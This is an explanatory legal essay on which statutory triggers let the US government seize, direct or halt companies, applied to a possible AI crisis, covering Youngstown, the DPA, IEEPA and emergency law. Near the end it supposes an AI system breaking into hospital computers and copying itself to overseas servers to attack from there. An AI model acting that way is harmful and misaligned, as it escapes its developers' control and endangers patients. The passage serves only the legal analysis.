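# What must happen before the US government can seize or direct a company, and which trigger would suit an AI crisis

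## What is a trigger, and why does it decide whether a takeover is lawful?

Certain laws allow the United States government to take over a privately owned factory, make a company fill government orders ahead of all others, or forbid it to supply a product. Congress wrote many of these laws for wars and strikes, and most can be used only after a particular event happens or a particular official makes a formal determination. That condition is the trigger. It can be a declaration of war, a company's refusal to fill a military order, or an official's finding that something endangers the public.

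The President needs such a law because the Constitution gives him no general power over private property. Article II makes him commander in chief and requires him to see that the laws are carried out, but Congress makes those laws and decides when the government may take property for public use. A lawful takeover therefore normally needs both a statute that grants the power and facts that meet the statute's condition. Harry Truman faced a crisis when he seized the steel mills in 1952, but he lost the leading case on the subject because he had not met the condition of any statute that allowed a seizure.

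### Seizing, directing and halting

The word "takeover" covers powers that differ considerably in what they leave the owners. Under a seizure power, the government takes possession or ownership of property, or runs a private facility itself. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, for example, took possession of most of the country's steel mills.

With a direction power, the owners keep the plant and the government tells them what to supply, or whom to supply first. Adam Levin, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, gives an example in his testimony to Congress, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). In April 2020, the health department used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 Korean War law, to place a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, while General Motors kept ownership of its factories.

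A halt power lets the government order a company to stop or restrict an activity. The Commerce Department used export control law this way on June 12, 2026 against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

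Less than four months earlier, in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to direct Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for its technology. Anthropic was refusing to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have been making: the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or a model retrained to remove its safeguards. He thinks the second would be much harder to defend under the DPA, because a retrained model looks like a new product. So the power to direct a company under the DPA has limits, even though it requires no war or emergency.

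Triggers matter most when a company refuses, so deals that the owners accept are a separate matter. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the shares that the Trump administration has taken in companies such as Intel, where management agreed.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The dispute began as an ordinary disagreement over new labor contracts. On December 18, 1951, the United Steelworkers gave notice that they would strike when their agreements expired at the end of the month. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and Truman then referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms. The union postponed its strike while the board worked, but the board's report produced no settlement. On April 4, 1952, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

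American troops were fighting in Korea, and steel went into nearly every weapon they used. A few hours before the strike deadline, Truman signed an executive order directing Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. The seizure was fairly mild in its daily effects. The companies' presidents stayed on as operating managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Sawyer set the terms of employment, and the mills would return to their owners only when he judged that national defense no longer required government possession.

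Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12.

The government's lawyers argued that a stoppage would so endanger the nation that the President had "inherent power" to prevent it, drawn from all his constitutional powers taken together. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black answered for the Supreme Court that any such power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and he looked first for an act of Congress.

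Two statutes let the President take property of this kind, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him take a plant whose owner had refused or failed to fill a defense order, but nobody had placed such orders with the seized mills. Title II of the DPA, as it then stood, let him acquire plants through condemnation, the court procedure by which a government takes property and pays for it. The government had not started condemnation proceedings, and in its brief it called that route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Black quoted this objection without discussing it, and the slowness of the procedure did not entitle the President to skip it.

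Congress had also deliberately left a seizure power out of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which deals with strikes that threaten the whole country. While Congress was writing the Act, the House voted more than three to one against an amendment that would have allowed seizure to protect public health and security. The Act instead provides for mediation, boards of inquiry and a temporary injunction.

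Black then turned to the Constitution and found no such power there. He wrote that, whatever a commander may do in a theater of war, taking private property to prevent a labor stoppage is "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities." On June 2, 55 days after the seizure order, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The strike followed and lasted 53 days.

An event becomes a trigger only when Congress has passed a law that gives the government a power if that event occurs. Truman's order to seize the steel mills cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950 and the fighting in Korea, but the government relied on no statute that allowed it to seize a mill because of either fact alone.

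### Jackson's three categories

Five of the six justices in the majority also wrote opinions of their own, which FindLaw reproduces. Later lawyers have leaned most on Justice Robert Jackson's. He had once advised a President himself, and he thought that presidential power rose and fell with the position that Congress had taken. He sorted cases into three groups:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is then at its maximum, and a seizure made under a statute would have "the strongest of presumptions" behind it.
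2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Here the President has only his own constitutional authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where events are likely to matter more than legal theory.
3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", because he keeps only his own constitutional powers minus whatever Congress holds over the subject.

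The steel seizure did not fit the first group, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Jackson also ruled out the second, because Congress had already laid down what to do when the government needed a plant's output (seize the plant after it refused an order, or condemn it) and when a strike threatened the general economy (use Taft-Hartley). Truman had used none of these procedures, so Jackson put the seizure in the third group.

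In the same strike and the same war, Truman could have acted with Congress's authorization, the strongest ground a President can have, if the government had ordered steel for the armed forces under the Selective Service Act of 1948 and the strike had stopped the mills from delivering on time. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the Act covers a producer who "fails" to deliver, where earlier laws had covered only one who "refused". A mill that was willing to deliver but shut by the strike might well have qualified.

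An unmet trigger puts a President in the third group only if a court reads the existing statutes as covering the problem, and the justices in the majority did not fully agree on how to decide that. Black's opinion leaves little room for a twilight zone. Clark thought that a President must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for a given type of crisis, but that where there are none, his power depends on how grave the situation is. Justice Harold Burton expressly left open what a President could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Justice Felix Frankfurter did not decide whether a President could order a short seizure that would lapse unless Congress approved it.

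Those reservations matter for AI because a President who seized an AI company's data centers to stop a dangerous system could argue that Congress has never prescribed a procedure for that kind of crisis. That is a better argument than Truman had. Opponents could reply that Jackson treated the seizure of industrial property in general as a field Congress had already covered. It is hard to predict which reading a court would adopt, so relying on the one that favors the President would be risky.

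Jackson wanted the condition in a statute, beyond the President's control, because he suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His example was Germany's Weimar constitution, which let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in serious danger. Governments used the clause more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended for good. Jackson did not object to strong emergency powers as long as someone other than the official using them controlled them.

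### Six kinds of trigger

Congress had often written such conditions into law. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that it had specifically authorized the executive to seize production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with limits. Some of those laws applied only in wartime or when war was imminent. Others applied only after an owner had refused to meet the government's needs or negotiations had failed, and some set a date for returning the plant. Jackson described emergency laws more broadly as powers that "lie dormant in normal times". The Attorney General had listed 99 of them in 1939.

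The conditions in today's law fall into six kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind of trigger | What must happen first | Example | What the government may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | The country is at war | Wartime transport law of 1916, now in Title 10 of the US Code | Seize transport systems |
| Armed hostilities | US forces are fighting, or foreigners have attacked the country | Confiscation clause of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), added in 2001 | Confiscate property of the foreign persons or countries responsible |
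| Declared emergency | The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat | IEEPA's main powers, from 1977 | Block or regulate dealings in property with a foreign interest |
| Refused order | A company refuses or fails to fill a defense order in time | Selective Service Act of 1948, Section 18 | Seize the plant |
| Danger finding | The President concludes that a major strike will imperil national health or safety | Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 | Seek a court order suspending the strike for up to 80 days |
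| None | The President judges that an order would promote the national defense | DPA, Title I | Direct a company to put that order first |

IEEPA appears twice because one statute can hold powers with different triggers, and the harsher power usually has a trigger that is harder to meet. The president can freeze a foreign owner's property after declaring an emergency, but can take it permanently only if the country is fighting or has been attacked. The list also changes over time. Congress let Title II of the DPA expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so of the two seizure statutes cited in Black's opinion, only the Selective Service Act still authorizes seizure.

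"None" in the last row means the law requires no special event. Title I is not limited to wartime, as the Roosevelt Institute (2026) points out, and its definition of national defense includes energy. The President must still judge that an order serves national defense, and a court may review whether the order complies with the statute.

The halt order against Anthropic belongs in this last group, since export controls need no war or declared emergency. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of them, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries but covered nearly all foreign nationals, and it is doubtful that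 answering a user's prompt counts as an export.

A trigger determines whether a takeover is lawful, but not how the company will respond. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order and complied the same day. Rozenshtein remarks that Hegseth did not need to win in court over the Pentagon's earlier threat if it was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

More than three months before Truman's seizure, the union announced that it intended to strike. Frankfurter thought Congress had counted on such warnings when it kept for itself the decision to seize strike-bound plants. A crisis at an AI company might leave much less time, and it might have none of the features in the table's first five rows. Suppose an American company's own system causes the danger in peacetime, with no foreign state or foreign owner involved and no government order for the company to refuse. Would any existing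 trigger be met, and if not, what should Congress enact instead?

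## Which powers wait for a war or armed hostilities, and what counts as either?

Some wartime takeover laws cover any company in the United States once the country is at war, whether or not the company has any connection with the enemy. The United States has been fighting Iran, on and off, since February 2026. If that conflict counts as a war, the government may already hold powers over AI companies that it would lack in peacetime.

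### What the four main statutes allow

The powers in section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exist only "[d]uring the time of war". The President may then regulate, compel or forbid dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can also make foreign property "vest" in an agency he chooses, which means the government becomes the owner and the agency can use or sell it. Despite the Act's name, the owner need not be an enemy, so the powers cover a Canadian pension fund's shares as well as an enemy government's.

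Congress extended section 5(b) beyond war to declared national emergencies in 1933, and removed that extension in 1977. Since then, the President has been able to use the powers against a new target only in a war. Presidents could keep using them against countries already targeted in July 1977, if they renewed them each year. The measures against North Korea, which went back to Truman's emergency of December 1950, lasted until George W. Bush ended them in June 2008.

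The industrial mobilization statute is section 4882 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. Before January 1, 2022, it was section 2538, the number used in older writing. Its condition is looser, since it applies "[i]n time of war or when war is imminent". The President, acting through the head of any department, may then order "necessary products or materials" from any person or manufacturing industry that usually makes or could make such things. The supplier must put the order ahead of its other business.

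If the supplier refuses to do that, to make the goods, or to sell them at a price the department head considers reasonable, the government may take "immediate possession" of the plant. The owner receives a fair rental, but anyone who fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years. So even in a war, the government can take a plant under section 4882 only if the owner refuses an order. The Selective Service Act allows a similar seizure without a war. A Navy version of section 4882, in the U.S. Code's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War*, covers factories equipped to build ships or war material.

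Transport owners have less protection. Section 2644 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the current form of the 1916 transport law, lets the President, through the Secretary of Defense, take over all or part of any transport system "[i]n time of war", even if the owner has refused nothing. He may use the system to move troops and equipment or "for other purposes related to the emergency", and may exclude other traffic as far as necessary.

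IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law, allows confiscation only while American forces are taking part in "armed hostilities", or after another country or its nationals have attacked the United States (section 1702(a)(1)(C), in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*). The clause does not use the word "war", and undeclared fighting is enough. An attack by a foreign terrorist group with no state behind it also qualifies.

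| Statute | Condition | What the government may do | Whose property | Who establishes the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act, section 5(b) | "During the time of war" | Take ownership of foreign property and control dealings in it | Any foreign country or foreign national | No official named; only Congress can declare war |
| Title 10, section 4882 | "In time of war or when war is imminent" | Place priority orders, and seize a plant after a refusal | Any person or manufacturing industry | No official named, even for "imminent" |
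| Title 10, section 2644 | "In time of war" | Take over transport systems | Any owner | No official named |
| IEEPA, section 1702(a)(1)(C) | Armed hostilities, or an attack by foreigners | Confiscate property | Foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack | The President declares an emergency and determines who took part; no official named for the hostilities |

### The second lock on confiscation

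The IEEPA clause may have the easiest trigger of the four to meet, because armed hostilities happen far more often than declared wars, but Congress limited whose property the President can take under it. The owner must be a foreign person, organization or country, and the President must determine that the owner "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" the hostilities or attacks. He must also have declared a national emergency over the threat, as for every other power in section 1702.

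Bush used the clause in March 2003, as American forces invaded Iraq, to confiscate certain Iraqi property through Executive Order 13290, which is listed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. Congress had authorized the invasion without declaring war, but the clause did not require a declaration. Bush could not have confiscated a German company's account at the same New York bank unless he determined that the company had helped Iraq fight. Even then, he could not have confiscated an American company's account, because the clause covers only foreign owners.

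The Trading with the Enemy Act is much harder to trigger but covers more owners. Once the country is at war, the government can use it to seize the property of any foreign owner, including citizens of allied countries.

### What counts as a "time of war"

Congress has the constitutional power to declare war but has not used it since the Second World War (Abraham 2026, *How did Trump order Iran attack without Congress approval?*). If "time of war" means a declared war, the three statutes that depend on that phrase have been unusable for most of the past 80 years.

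Congress has more often passed an authorization for the use of military force, a statute that permits fighting against a described enemy without declaring war. Its 2001 authorization covered those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and its 2002 one covered Iraq.

Presidents have also fought without either. In those cases they rely on their own powers as commander in chief under Article II, and the main statute limiting them is the War Powers Resolution of 1973. According to NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026), the resolution recognizes three grounds for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. It limits any other use of forces in hostilities to 60 days, which the President can extend to 90 to withdraw troops safely.

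The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has its own definition of war, which it developed to decide when a President needs Congress's approval before a military operation. The office looks at the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration." *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes the office's view that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" qualify as war, typically ones that expose American troops to significant risk for a long time. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once ran the office, knows of no case in which it used the test to tell a President no.

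Courts have not settled on a single meaning of "war" either. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld an order to remove a German as an enemy alien three years after Germany surrendered, reasoning that Congress and the President decide when a war ends. In *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), it held that a soldier's crime in June 1949 had happened "in time of peace", although the formal state of war with Germany and Japan was not yet over. On this approach, the country can be at war under one law and at peace under another, depending on Congress's purpose in each.

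The highest military court also interpreted "time of war" in two different ways during Vietnam. In *United States v. Anderson* (1968), it treated Vietnam as a time of war under a rule that removed the time limit for prosecuting soldiers who were absent without leave. Two years later, in *United States v. Averette*, it refused to let a court-martial try a contractor's civilian employee in Vietnam, because it held that for civilians "time of war" meant a war declared by Congress.

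A Civil War case gives a President better support. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court accepted that a war existed although Congress had not declared one, and it treated Abraham Lincoln's proclamation of a blockade as conclusive evidence of war. Truman also acted on a broad reading of "war". In August 1950, two months into the undeclared war in Korea, he used the 1916 transport law to take over the railroads during a labor dispute.

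None of those court decisions concerned the seizure of a factory, so they give only rough guidance. They do suggest that the answer may differ among the three statutes:

- **Transport (section 2644).** The case for including undeclared war is strongest here. An army needs railroads and aircraft whether or not Congress has voted, and Truman's use of the law is a precedent.
- **Industrial mobilization (section 4882).** This is harder to call. The power to act when war is "imminent" implies that Congress did not want the government to wait for a vote. On the other hand, the section can send civilians to prison, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly.
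- **Trading with the Enemy Act (section 5(b)).** The case is weakest here. The Act's definitions date "the beginning of the war" from midnight at the end of the day on which Congress declares it. Section 5(b) does use a slightly different phrase, and it lets the President define its terms as long as he respects its purposes. But Congress removed the emergency trigger in 1977, and a President who declared some lesser conflict to be a "time of war" would be putting much of it back.

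A declared war can also keep section 5(b) in force long after the fighting ends. In March 1921, more than two years after the armistice, Congress resolved that various wartime laws should operate as though the First World War had ended, but according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Trading with the enemy Act*, it expressly excluded that Act.

### The conflict with Iran

American and Israeli forces began large-scale strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Donald Trump warned that there might be American casualties and said "that often happens in war". *Are Trump's strikes against Iran legal?* (Berman and Cole, 2026) reported that the White House had by then given the public no legal justification, though Trump had relied on Article II for earlier operations against Iran and Venezuela. According to SOFREP's *Imminence and Authority*, neither of the existing authorizations clearly covers a broad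 attack on Iran.

Iran retaliated at once. On March 1, one of its drones killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026), which carries reporting by CBS News, quotes an Army report calling the first Iranian barrage "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". Trump notified Congress on March 2, which started the 60-day clock.

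The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April. When the 60 days ran out on May 1, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated" (CBS News, *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, 2026). Congress had not authorized the hostilities. The United States was still blockading Iranian ports and keeping more than 50,000 service members in the Middle East.

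American and Iranian forces were trading strikes again by June 10 (Caldwell, 2026, *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions*). On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing Trump to withdraw from the conflict. It was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction under the 1973 War Powers Resolution (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Dave DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains that this type of measure does not go to the President for signature. That makes it legally weak, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 against several ways Congress had overridden the executive without passing a law. Trump continued the war, and in July Finucane and Bridgeman (2026, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*) accused him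 of defying Congress.

The conflict's status remained unclear in the autumn. After the midterm elections in November, Trump called the war "effectively over", while American forces were still striking Iran's Qeshm Island. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports that US officials described those strikes as "defensive". Later that month the Senate rejected another war-powers resolution by 48 votes to 51. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) put the American death toll at 23. At the start of December the blockade was still in force, and Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*.

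### Which conditions did the conflict meet?

The conflict almost certainly met the main condition of IEEPA's confiscation clause. The United States was plainly "engaged in armed hostilities" between February 28 and the April ceasefire. That claim became harder to defend after May 1, when the President told Congress that the hostilities were over, but the strikes from June onward would support it again. Both chambers of Congress also treated the hostilities as ongoing when they directed Trump to remove American forces from them.

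The clause also applies when a foreign country has attacked the United States, so Iran's attack of March 1 gives the government a further argument that does not depend on the state of the ceasefire. Someone could object that the drone hit a base in Kuwait, not the United States itself. The War Powers Resolution lists attacks on the armed forces separately from attacks on the United States, and IEEPA mentions only attacks on the United States. A court would be unlikely to accept that objection after a barrage on that scale, and the earlier hostilities would satisfy the clause anyway.

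The requirement for a declared emergency was also met, because Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979 and his successors have kept it in force. So the President could probably confiscate the Iranian government's property in the United States, and the property there of foreign companies he determined had helped Iran fight.

Whether 2026 was a "time of war" is much less certain. Congress neither declared war nor authorized force, so a strict reading rules it out. On a factual reading, months of strikes, 23 American deaths and a naval blockade resemble war, and the *Prize Cases* make the blockade especially hard to dismiss as evidence. The conflict may even meet the Office of Legal Counsel's demanding test.

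But the administration would have trouble making that argument. Trump told reporters on April 30 that it was "a military operation—I don't call it a war", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "[w]e are not at war", according to Common Dreams' *It Needs to End. Now* (2026). If the government called the conflict a war in court in order to seize a plant, it would strengthen the claim that Trump had needed Congress's approval to start it. The Yale law professor Jed Rubenfeld sets out that claim in *How Far Can Trump Go in Iran?* (2026), citing the statement in the *Prize Cases* that a President cannot "initiate" a war on his own. Government lawyers could cite *Lee v. Madigan* to answer that "war" need not mean the same thing in a procurement law as in the Constitution. That answer is respectable, but it would be awkward after months of official denials.

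The word "imminent" in section 4882 raises a separate problem, because it could let the government place compulsory orders before a conflict begins, without any other branch's agreement. Shortly before the strikes, American forces were in position and the President was reportedly days from a decision. If an undeclared conflict of this size counts as war, then war was imminent in late February, and the government could have started placing orders then.

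### Could an unrelated war open a power over an American AI company?

The President could not use the confiscation clause against an American frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), because the developer isn't a foreign person and did not help Iran attack anyone. If a foreign fund that owned shares in the developer had helped Iran, the President could confiscate those shares. The government would then be a shareholder, usually a minority one, with no right to run the company.

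If foreign hackers stole an American model and attacked the United States with it, the attack would satisfy the condition, but the President could still take only the property of the hackers and of foreigners who helped them. If the developer's own system caused the harm with no foreigner involved, the harm would not satisfy the condition.

In a declared war, the President could use the Trading with the Enemy Act, which covers all foreign owners. In a war with Iran, for example, he could take the shares of a Gulf sovereign wealth fund or a Japanese bank in an American AI company. If foreigners owned a majority, he could gain control of the company. He might also try to direct the company's operations, on the theory that foreign shareholders have an "interest" in its data centers. That argument would be weak, since shareholders do not ordinarily own a company's assets. Section 5(b) also excludes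 imports and exports of "informational materials", and an AI company would surely claim that exception for the text its models produce.

Section 4882 is the most serious possibility, because it covers Americans and requires no connection between the supplier and the war. Suppose the Pentagon had ordered a version of Claude without its safeguards, and a court accepted 2026 as a time of war. Rozenshtein's objection that a retrained model looks like a new product would be weaker than under the DPA, because section 4882 extends to goods a supplier is "capable of" producing. The government would still have to show that the model was necessary and that software counts as a product or material.

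Seizing the company after a refusal would be harder. The power covers a plant that can manufacture "arms or ammunition, parts thereof, or necessary supplies for the armed forces". A data center that runs a model for the Pentagon arguably provides a military supply, but "manufacture" is an odd word for running a model. The next section of Title 10 provides for a list of plants equipped to make arms and ammunition, so Congress evidently had factories in mind.

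Section 4882 is a worse fit if the government wants to stop a dangerous system. It lets the government demand products and, if the company refuses, run the plant to make them. It does not let the government order a company to stop training a model or to withdraw one from the market. Seizing a data center to switch it off would go against the law's purpose, which is to secure production.

The 1916 transport law would not help either, because it covers a "system of transportation" and a data center is not one, though a company that runs driverless taxis might own one. When Woodrow Wilson's government wanted to take over the telephone and telegraph networks in 1918, Congress passed a separate resolution to allow it, which suggests that the 1916 law did not cover even communication lines.

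Hegseth threatened Anthropic in the month the Iran strikes began. He relied on the DPA, which does not require a war, rather than section 4882.

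## What does declaring a national emergency unlock?

A President can declare a national emergency at any time, even in peacetime. The declaration activates statutes that Congress has already passed, each with its own limits, but does not itself give the President authority over anyone's property. Elizabeth Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that a President's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, not the Constitution.

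Only the President can declare a national emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on December 2, 2026 that "AI is a national emergency", but he cannot declare one, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. If Trump had signed a declaration that afternoon, he would have gained some powers over money, reservists and foreign property. He probably would not have gained the power to take over an American AI company or shut down its models.

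### How the National Emergencies Act works

In 1973 Richard Nixon threatened to use a forgotten Civil War law to keep funding military operations in Cambodia if Congress refused him the money. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts how a special Senate committee afterward searched the federal statutes for words such as "emergency" and "invasion" and found more than 470 emergency powers. Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which left most of those powers in other laws but gave Presidents a common procedure for using them.

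The President first declares an emergency, sends the declaration to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency. According to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, no other law gives a general definition either, so in practice an emergency exists when the President says it does. Presidents have declared emergencies over a hostage crisis, a hurricane, swine flu and trade deficits.

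Next, the President must name the statutes he intends to use. Neither he nor any other official may use an emergency power until he has done so, under section 1631 of Title 50 (available on GovInfo, the government's publishing site). He can name the statutes in the declaration or add them later by executive order. Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency on March 13, 2020, and two weeks later issued an order that allowed him to call up military reservists. In an AI emergency, the President could likewise start with one or two minor statutes and add harsher ones later.

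The President must also report the emergency's costs to Congress for every six months it lasts. The emergency ends on its first anniversary unless he publishes a renewal notice during the 90 days before that date. Barack Obama's 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed this way. Others have lasted for decades. Carter's Iran emergency is the oldest still in force, and Trump renewed it in November 2025.

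Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto that resolution like any bill. The 1976 Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, the type of measure they used over Iran in June 2026. After the Supreme Court ruled against such measures in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution. Once one chamber has passed the resolution, the Act gives a committee of the other 15 days to report it, and the full chamber must vote within three days after that.

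In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Congress succeeded in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. The Preamble reports that Congress has almost entirely ignored this duty.

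The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that runs to June 24, 2026, records 91 declarations since the Act took effect. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them in the preceding year, so about that many were in force. Trump declared at least one more in August. The center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, has also counted the legal powers a declaration can activate. An older edition of its guide listed 136, and WBHM puts the newer figure at about 150.

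*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration of national emergency. But most emergency powers, such as waiving the rules on dumping garbage at sea or banning exports of farm products, have little to do with seizing companies.

### The energy emergency of January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14156, which declared a national emergency over energy. In it, he called insufficient domestic energy production an "unusual and extraordinary threat" and blamed it mainly on the Biden administration's policies. The National Emergencies Act allowed this because it does not require an emergency to have a foreign cause.

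Diamond reports that federal agencies have relied on the declaration to keep coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews for energy and mining projects. Trump also used it to waive requirements in the Defense Production Act. Title III of that law lets the President strengthen domestic industry with loans, purchases and other financial support, but normally requires him to satisfy several conditions first. He can waive them during a declared national emergency. The Brennan Center lists five presidential determinations under Title III on April 20, 2026 that relied on the energy emergency.

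These measures gave the government considerable influence over energy companies, but the companies stayed in private hands. The declaration activated no power to take over an oil field. Even the orders that kept coal plants running depended on the Federal Power Act, which has a separate trigger. By October 2026, the war with Iran had caused a real fuel shortage, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Vowed to Stop an "Energy Emergency"* judged the emergency powers useless against the resulting high prices. That was mostly because of the size of the world oil market, but it also shows that declaring an emergency may give the President powers that do not fit the problem.

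A declaration about a dangerous AI system would probably run into the same difficulty. Trump could declare the emergency even if an American company had caused the danger without any foreign involvement. He could then waive the limits on Title III to spend more freely on, say, defensive software, or call up reservists with technical skills. Neither power would let him order a company to stop training a model. Opponents might call the emergency a pretext, but his larger problem would be finding a statute to cite that authorizes such an order.

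### What IEEPA adds

The great majority of declared emergencies rely on IEEPA, which also contains the most obvious power to freeze a company's assets. But a declaration alone does not activate it. The President must be dealing with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He may use the powers only against the threat for which he declared the emergency, so a new threat requires a new declaration.

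IEEPA's central power is blocking, which most people call freezing. The owner of a blocked bank account, building or shareholding still owns it but cannot sell, move or use it without a license from the Treasury. The government becomes the owner when it confiscates property during armed hostilities, but not when it blocks property, so officials cannot sell a blocked factory and keep the proceeds.

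A freeze can still have nearly the same effects as a takeover. IEEPA lets the President "direct and compel" dealings in foreign property as well as forbid them. Carter and Ronald Reagan used this power to settle the hostage crisis with Iran. They ordered American banks to hand over frozen Iranian assets and cancelled the claims that American creditors had placed on those assets in court. The Supreme Court upheld those orders in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), but in 2026 it refused to let Trump use the same statute to impose tariffs.

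A foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, but the Treasury defines "interest" broadly enough to include indirect interests. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from its money. An American AI developer has foreign customers and usually foreign investors, so the government could make a similar argument about its bank accounts. The analogy is weak, because a charity holds its money for others and a company does not. A federal judge in Ohio also ruled in 2009 that the Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment by freezing another American charity's assets without a warrant.

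The requirement that the threat have a foreign source is a more serious obstacle, although Presidents have found ways to fit domestic problems to it. On August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency to protect the American power grid. His order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), relies on IEEPA. The danger he identified came from foreign-made equipment that could leave the grid open to sabotage, according to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026).

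A President could describe an AI danger in similar terms, by declaring that foreign spies were trying to steal American models or that data centers depended on chips made abroad. Either could be true, and courts rarely question such judgments. But his orders would have to address the spies or the chips. He could ban a suspect supplier or freeze a thief's assets. He would find it much harder to justify stopping an American company from training a model on the grounds that the model itself was dangerous.

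### Could the 2015 cyber emergency reach a model built at home?

One existing emergency covers a related subject, cyberattacks. Obama declared it on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, after a series of foreign cyberattacks. The Brennan Center's list shows that Presidents have amended the order five times and Trump renewed the emergency on March 24, 2026. The order lets the Treasury freeze the property of people responsible for serious cyberattacks launched or directed from abroad. An amendment in June 2025 limited new designations under the order to foreign persons.

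Suppose an American company's AI system broke into hospital computers during a test. The order would not cover the company, because the attack began in the United States and the company is not foreign. If the system had copied itself to rented servers overseas and attacked from there, government lawyers might have a stronger case, because they could say that the activity originated abroad. But the system is not a foreign person whose property the Treasury can freeze, and a court would probably trace the threat back to the American company that built and ran it.

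Trump could amend the order to cover Americans again. That would remove one obstacle, but he cannot remove IEEPA's foreign-source test by executive order.

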